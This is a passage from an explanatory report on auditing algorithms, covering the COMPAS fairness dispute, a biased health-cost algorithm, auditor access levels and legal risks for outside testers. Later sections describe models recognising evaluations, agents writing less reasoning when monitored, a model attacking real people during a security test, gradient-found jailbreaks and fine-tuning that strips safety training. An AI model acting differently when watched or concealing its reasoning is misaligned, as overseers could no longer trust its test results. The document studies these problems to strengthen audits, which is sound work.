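Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a looser version that also works for scores that aren't percentages. A given score must carry the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Write Y = 1 for a person who reoffends, S for the score, and b and w for Black and white defendants. Then for every score s:

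P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, w)

Predictive parity, a related condition, requires groups to have equal PPV at a chosen cutoff. A calibrated score can fail this condition because the people above the cutoff in one group may have higher scores on average than those in the other.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, these definitions became the subject of a public argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that courts use scores like these at every stage, starting with setting bond amounts.

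ProPublica explained its calculations in a separate article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial, then searched the county's court records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases suggested that just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

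ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any COMPAS score of 5 or above (labeled "medium" or "high") as a flag. It used the sheriff's classifications for race. After dropping people with missing records or too short a follow-up, it had 7,214 defendants, 6,150 of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
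| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share who reoffended | 51.43% | 39.36% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 62.97% | 59.13% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS had flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not, and it had failed to flag white defendants who did reoffend far more often than Black defendants who did. The 95% interval for the gap in false positive rates runs from about 18 to 25 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain that gap.

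Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both races. Of the defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, a difference just within the range of chance. Anthony Flores and two co-authors added that the scores were calibrated by race. Chouldechova reanalyzed ProPublica's data and confirmed both sides' factual claims. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had predictive parity at the cutoff that ProPublica used, but its error rates differed widely by race.

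The disparity remained when ProPublica raised its cutoff, which some critics thought was too low because it counted medium scores as flags. When only scores of 8 or more counted, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge.

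COMPAS's calibration by sex was much worse but drew less attention. Among people with high scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake, which went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. Court records ran only to April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

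The false positive rates didn't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The predictive values fell to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and slightly weakens Northpointe's defense, since a six-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply without noticing the problem.

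### Why both sides could be right

Both claims can hold at once because of an identity that Chouldechova derived. For any tool that either flags a person or doesn't:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

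The identity comes from counting. In a group of 1,000 people, 1,000 × p reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. ProPublica's counts fit the identity, with false positive rates of 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants.

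Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both.

- In the group with the 50% base rate, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. With a PPV of 60%, there must be 200 wrong flags among the 500 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 40%.
- In the group with the 40% base rate, 400 people reoffend and the tool flags 240 of them. That means 160 wrong flags among 600 people, and a false positive rate of 27%.

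The tool performs equally well in both groups on two of the three measures, so it must perform unequally on the third. Its designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% and keep the PPV at 60% only if the tool flagged 90% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%. The false negative rates would then differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for reoffenders in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet them only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates risk without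 a computer.

### What the identity does not settle

The identity means that COMPAS's error rates had to differ somewhat between Black and white defendants, but not by as much as ProPublica found. Suppose COMPAS had missed only 28% of white reoffenders, the same share as for Black reoffenders, with its predictive values unchanged. The white false positive rate would then have been 32% instead of 23%, and the gap would have been much smaller. To do this, COMPAS would have had to predict white defendants' behavior more accurately, and the identity doesn't show whether anyone could build such a tool.

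Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation about which measure to equalize. The choice depends largely on what happens to the people flagged. If every flag meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about 6.4 days more than white defendants who would not have reoffended (30 × (0.4485 − 0.2345)). That seems a strong reason to care about false positives when a flag leads to punishment. When a flag leads to extra support, a false positive may help the person flagged, and the people the tool misses have the stronger complaint.

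Each way of rebalancing COMPAS has a drawback. Chouldechova calculates that equalizing the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by giving each racial group its own cutoff. But then the same label would correspond to a different chance of reoffending in each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret it differently by race.

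The base rates may also be wrong. ProPublica's data recorded arrests, while COMPAS is supposed to predict crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If half of each group reoffended, but police caught 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 40% and 30%. That difference in policing alone would make an auditor's fairness measures conflict.

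Vadlamani and colleagues cite the COMPAS dispute as evidence that an audit needs a clear criterion, because without one, two analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts. Publishing the four counts for each group, as ProPublica did, also lets readers who prefer another measure calculate it themselves. ProPublica released the full dataset as well, which let Barenstein find the mistake.

### Predicting cost in place of need

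The COMPAS dispute was mostly about how to compare predictions with an outcome, but the main problem with one health algorithm was the outcome its developer had chosen to predict. Hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to pick patients for programs with extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

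At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anemia. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer cutoff by replacing the healthiest white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

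The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict what a patient would cost the following year, assuming that expensive patients are the ones who need help. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care or were treated differently when they got it. Even when the algorithm predicted costs accurately, it therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

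An auditor who had checked the scores' calibration against cost would have passed the algorithm. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Calibration is always relative to a particular outcome, and finding the bias depended on comparing the scores with health instead of cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues could do this only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, along with the same patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. Someone without this data who sent invented patients through the algorithm might have noticed that some sick people got low scores, but would not have learned why. The data came from the hospital, a customer of the algorithm's manufacturer, and the researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The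 study was a third-party audit by the usual classification, although few third parties get access to this much data.

The researchers also trained three algorithms of their own. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The 26.7% figure is a more realistic guide to what a new algorithm could achieve than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can predict perfectly. Doctors, who made many of the enrollment decisions, corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

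The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and again found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The two sides began an unpaid collaboration to include the improvement in a future version.

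The company's public response was more defensive. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum. New York's financial and health regulators told the company to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the study had confirmed that the model predicted cost well, as it was designed to do. That was true, but hospitals were using the model to find patients who needed care.

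### Subgroups, guessed race and test samples

An auditor who tests enough subgroups will find a disparity even in a fair system. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations. If none of them faces a real disparity and the auditor runs 40 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to fall below 0.00125. The nine-point gap in the hiring example, with a p-value of about 0.04, would no longer count as significant.

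The correction also makes real disparities harder to detect, and the subgroups are small. If the 400 applicants were split evenly among 40 subgroups, each would have ten. Bandy called for more audits of people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as Black women, whom separate audits by race and sex could both miss. Such audits need much larger samples or a short list of subgroups chosen in advance. Auditors can also search freely in one part of the data and then test what they find on the rest, as AdFisher did.

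The impact ratio has a version of this problem too, because it compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If the highest rate is 60%, from a group where three of five applicants were selected, a group with a 30% rate has an impact ratio of 0.50.

Auditors often don't know people's race, so they guess it from names or addresses. Random errors in the guesses make a disparity look smaller, because each group then contains some members of the other. At the error rates Sweeney found when she checked names against photographs, a true gap of nine points between Black and white applicants would appear as about 7.6.

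Labeling errors that are related to the outcome can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose an auditor of mortgage decisions infers race from neighborhood. Black applicants in mostly white areas are counted as white, and if they are richer than other Black applicants, the remaining "Black" group will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. Self-reported race, which Obermeyer and colleagues took from hospital records, avoids this guesswork. Résumé experiments don't have this problem, because they test the effect of the name itself.

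A confidence interval accounts only for random error in sampling from the auditor's chosen population, not for differences between that population and the people who use the system. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of English questions and 10% of Swahili questions wrong. An auditor who asks equal numbers of each will report an error rate of 6%, and asking more questions will only make that figure more precise. If 95% of real questions are in English and the rest are in Swahili, the error rate for users as a whole is 2.4%. Reporting each language separately would avoid the confusion and show the 10% error rate that the average hides.

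Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same AI models very differently, so a single overall score may describe neither. ProPublica's figures come from one Florida county, which it chose partly for the state's open-records laws. Obermeyer and colleagues also began with a single hospital, and only the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients showed that the bias was national.

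## What access an auditor needs and how an audit can be deceived

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the flaw in the health algorithm because they had a hospital's patient records. An auditor checking whether a chatbot still has a dangerous ability that its developer tried to remove would not need patient records, but might need to retrain the model.

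### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Does the same résumé score lower under a woman's name? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | How close did the model come to a different answer? |
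| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model | Does the model keep a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results, details of deployment | Did the developer know about the problem before launch? |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Activations are the values it computes from them while processing a particular input, and gradients show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.

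An auditor learns more per query from output probabilities than from outputs alone. Suppose a hiring model recommends the same candidate under a male name and under a female one. The outputs are identical, but if the probability of a recommendation was 0.95 under the male name and 0.60 under the female one, the name matters a great deal, and with a slightly weaker résumé the candidate might have lost the recommendation under the female name.

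More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still can't tell from them what the training data contained. Diakopoulos argues that access should match the scope of the audit, but in practice access mostly depends on who the auditor is. Vadlamani and colleagues list white-box access as typical for a company's own teams, grey-box access for trusted third parties, and black-box access for outside researchers, campaign groups and users.

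### The case against relying on outputs

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box access is useful but think a rigorous audit needs more access.

Their main reason is that nobody can try every input, so queries can't prove that a system has no failures. Some failures occur only on inputs that no tester would think of, such as strings that look like gibberish. With gradients, a program can search for these inputs efficiently. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching this way on open models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. So outsiders can sometimes find these inputs without white-box access to the target, but only if a similar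 enough open model exists.

Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if another company later uses the model without the filter. Retraining the model can settle some of these questions. Researchers have undone a language model's safety training almost entirely by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples, which suggests that the safety training had hidden the model's ability to give harmful answers without removing it.

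Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Even if the answers match, they might differ on another question. A white-box auditor can test whether a classifier can identify the conservative user from the model's activations. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to either side, though a better classifier might still succeed.

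This part of the argument relies partly on tools that don't yet work well. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model. The case for outside-the-box access is stronger because such access needs no new science. For example, auditors of widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

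Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether "we found no problem" came from asking the model a few hundred questions or from months of testing with access to its weights.

### What companies stand to lose

Developers worry that auditors will expose trade secrets or users' personal data, or let someone copy the model. Criminals could also use a leaked model to harm the public. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

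Black-box access has risks too. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that people have used ordinary queries to work out features of a model's design, extract parts of its training data and train cheaper imitations. Companies still sell this access to millions of customers, so they evidently accept some risk of copying when the sales are profitable.

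Several safeguards would let auditors see more without giving them a copy of the model. A company can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers and return only the results. It can also give the auditor a mock model to develop tests on, then run the finished tests on the real one. For unrestricted access, auditors can work at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors already do. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a bigger source of leaks than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

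This technology is still unfinished. Some results that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so a company needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to rule on its objections. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. In principle, these can keep the weights hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the developer, so the developer can't prepare for the questions.

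For the most part, companies' concerns justify controlling how auditors get access much more than they justify refusing it. But without a legal duty to provide access, developers have strong incentives to give as little as possible, and evaluators of the most capable models negotiate terms with each company separately.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Besides access, an auditor needs enough queries and enough computing power to analyze the answers, which the argument over access tends to leave out. Goyal and colleagues varied access, queries and computing power together. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to take whatever the auditor can see of a model and estimate whatever the auditor wants to know.

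For each combination of data, compute and access, the team trained a probe with only those resources and scored it on cases it hadn't seen. The team measured data by the number of queries and compute by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next level added raw scores or probabilities, and further levels added hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. The team ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

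They plotted the results as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of resources that produce equally good audits, just as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. If a curve runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit.

The team trained 1,650 small classifiers to have fairness gaps of many sizes. The probe estimated each classifier's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more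 of them.

Some fairness audits need data that queries can't supply. The probes measured demographic parity, which doesn't depend on whether a prediction was right. But to compare COMPAS's error rates, ProPublica needed arrest records.

**Manipulated answers.** Here the team trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who cheats. When the auditor submitted a case, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a similar case that got the opposite decision. The probe had to tell the honest reports from the swapped ones.

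The team scored probes by the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.50. With only the classifier's yes or no, probes scored about 0.50 however many queries or parameters they had, because a manipulated "no" looks the same as an honest one. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. This brought the average to about 0.69, which includes probes that had just one query per classifier. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

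**Lies.** The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, hidden instructions told a model to deceive the user about facts it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. Its scores, averaged over the models, were roughly as follows.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
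| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

To reach a score of 0.90, an auditor with no access to hidden layers would need 3,000 transcripts, while one with access to a single layer would need fewer than 100. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. This is useful when negotiating access, because a company that would never hand over the weights might agree to share one layer's activations.

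The trade-off between collecting more transcripts and having access to a model's layers varied by model, though. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule that sets the same level of access for every model could therefore be wrong for some of them.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the layers and the most training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model picked a wrong answer because the user seemed to intend harm, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made these results slightly worse. The probes had apparently learned to recognize one kind of lie, perhaps partly from traces of the hidden instruction to lie. An auditor who doesn't know in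 advance how a model might deceive people can't count on a score of 0.98.

There are other reasons not to apply the numbers directly. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks took only five inputs each and learned from synthetic data. The probes learned from over a thousand similar classifiers for which the team knew the right answer, and no outside auditor has such a collection. The level curves also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by test score, so they look better than a typical run would. But a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The broad finding that the most valuable resource depends on the question seems likely to generalize, though the exact trade-offs between resources probably won't.

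### Passing the test and failing on the road

The manipulation task has a precedent in the car industry. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully during them. On ordinary roads, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not represent emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

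An AI developer could cheat in much the same way if it could recognize the auditor's queries, for example from a known account or a published list of test questions. It could then handle those queries differently and leave the system unchanged for everyone else. This needn't involve deliberate fraud. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a metric start to work for the metric and lose sight of what it was meant to track.

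Researchers call this kind of deception fairwashing when it hides discrimination. Suppose a lender's software approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. A regulator sends the lender those 200 applications and asks for the software's decisions. The lender runs the software but changes ten of the women's rejections to approvals before returning the results. The impact ratio is now 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The lender has altered only 5% of the answers, and each altered answer looks like an ordinary approval.

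A company can also mislead an auditor by choosing which answers to show, without altering any of them. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, in a 2019 paper cited by Goyal and colleagues, studied how a biased sample of decisions can make a system look fair without arousing suspicion. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a system's owner produced innocent-looking explanations for harmful decisions. They also note that the reasons a language model gives for its answer often aren't the ones that produced it, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

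### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but a language model can learn to recognize one without anyone programming it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning after learning they were being monitored.

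The 96% is easy to misread, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and may act the same way regardless. Anthropic has a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect. The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used tools for reading the model's internal states on transcripts of its behavioral tests. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema found almost no information on whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Until someone measures that, outsiders can't correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

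A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

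Good behavior is harder to interpret. In an earlier set of tests, UK AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Opus 4.7 never actively did so, but the institute still advised caution, partly because models were getting better at noticing tests. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results were guaranteed to match a system's behavior in practice, a claim that is now hard to defend.

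The problem also looks likely to grow. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report from May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. By December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

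### Checking the test against the real system

An auditor can make a test harder to recognize by not announcing it, as sock puppet audits have always done. In the lending example, the regulator could pick eight of the 40 women whom the lender reported as approved, at random, and submit the same applications through the ordinary website. Ten of the 40 approvals are false, so the check would expose the lender about 92% of the time, provided that the website didn't recognize the applications as a test.

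Unannounced audits are less useful when the language model itself can detect signs of a test, because a secret test can still look artificial. They are also impossible before release, when outsiders can't access the model unless the developer arranges it.

Auditors can instead look at what the system did for real users. Diakopoulos considers data from real people stronger evidence than data from simulated ones, partly because the company has less room to dispute it. If a chatbot refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time in tests but 90% of the time in comparable real conversations, either the model behaves differently when it detects a test or the test is unrealistic. Auditors have to compare similar requests, since real users mostly ask about other things. They also need private conversations, which users must donate or the company must share, unless the law gives researchers a right to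 them. This method finds harms only after they occur, which is too late for those that should never happen even once.

Access to a model's internals can help auditors before release. Apollo Research (2026), itself an outside evaluator, argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could appear harmless throughout an evaluation. There is some experimental support for this. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. However, they also cite Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, who found that lie detectors with white-box access were only slightly better than those without it.

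A dishonest company could, in theory, also fake the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues think this would be much harder than changing an answer, because many layers of activations would have to fit both the input and the output. The auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to notice a mismatch. On-site access makes faking them harder still, since the auditor can watch the model run.

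## Legal risks for outside testers and the reporting of flaws

A regulator who suspects a lender of altering its answers can send the same applications through the public website without warning. A researcher or journalist who tries this with invented applicants will usually break the website's terms of service, the contract that users accept when they open an account. These terms commonly ban false information, fake accounts and automated data collection. Companies use the bans against fraudsters who create fake accounts and spammers who harvest personal data, but the bans also forbid most sock puppet and scraping audits.

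Breaking a contract normally exposes someone to a lawsuit or the loss of an account. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information from any computer connected to the internet by accessing it "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. If a website's terms determine what is authorized, giving a false name on a job site could be a federal crime.

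### Two court cases about authorization

Wilson and Mislove, the computer scientists who also examined pymetrics, wanted to test whether job sites such as LinkedIn and Monster discriminate. They planned to post fake jobs, create fake job seekers and see whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the candidates. They would label each profile and posting as fake so that nobody wasted time on it. In June 2016 they sued the government, together with a journalism group and two other researchers. The case is named after one of those researchers, Christian Sandvig, the first author of the 2014 paper on audit designs.

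The government argued that the researchers had little to fear. But a Justice Department official testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible", and Mislove testified that he worried about exposing students to criminal charges. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia resolved the question in the researchers' favor, concluding that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that terms are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning of what might be a crime, and that criminal liability for breaking them would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature".

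Under the court's test, a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check that verifies who is entitled to enter. Someone who logs in with a stolen password bypasses the gate, but a researcher who opens a fake account and logs in with that account's password does not.

The decision did not protect researchers from civil lawsuits for breaking a site's terms. The court did not decide whether they could use a real company's details to enter a part of a site reserved for businesses. Because it found no crime, it also did not decide whether the Constitution protects this kind of research. The court had ruled in 2018 that the law did prohibit fake accounts, but later changed its position. The ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case summary from the researchers' side, calls the result a victory but "just one judge's opinion".

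The Supreme Court considered the same law a year later in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used a law enforcement database to look up license plates for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains the 6–3 decision in his favor. People violate the CFAA when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as a forbidden folder, but not when they merely have a bad motive for obtaining information they are entitled to see. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

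This helps auditors, because a term that allows people to view job listings but not to study them restricts only their purpose. However, in a footnote the Court declined to say whether only technology can block access or whether a contract can too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work, which would not be a crime under a rule that computers are for business only, but conceivably might be under a rule against opening the games folder at all. It also remained unclear whether a company can block access by sending a particular person a letter telling them to stay out. Researchers who receive such a letter are therefore in a weaker position than those who have only ignored the terms.

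### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook showed in 2021 that a company can disrupt an audit without going to court. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a public site about political advertising on Facebook. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out how advertisers had targeted them. The researchers collected this information through data donation, in which volunteers used a browser extension, Ad Observer, that gathered Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing each ad.

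According to *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* (2021), a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the pair, Facebook demanded two weeks before the 2020 presidential election that they stop. It closed their accounts in August 2021, hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation around the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The closures also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools, including the ad archive.

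Clark (2021) gave Facebook's side in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, and had given them 45 days to comply with its October letter. Clark wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had also offered the researchers a larger dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 elections, but they declined the offer.

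The Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* reported the researchers' answer that they avoided collecting names, user ID numbers and friend lists, and that thousands of volunteers had willingly installed the extension. The volunteers' consent does not fully answer a complaint about people who had not volunteered. But Facebook's action didn't fit its complaint very well either. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, noted that Facebook closed the researchers' personal accounts but left the extension alone.

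Facebook had also said that it acted in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days after the shutdown, FTC official Levine (2021) rejected any suggestion that the order required it. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine wrote that the order left Facebook free to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine did not order Facebook to restore the accounts. Edelson later told the radio station WHYY, in *How external researchers struggle to understand the ‘black box’ of Facebook*, that both researchers were still banned and relied on a partner to get data.

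The dispute did not settle who should decide when a privacy objection outweighs the public's interest in an audit. In practice, Facebook decided, although it was the company being audited. In 2018, the Knight Institute had asked Facebook to add an exception for public-interest research to its terms, and more than 200 researchers supported the request the next year.

### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

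Auditors of language models depend on accounts even more than auditors of social media do, because a chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked, while anyone can see a public post. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers.

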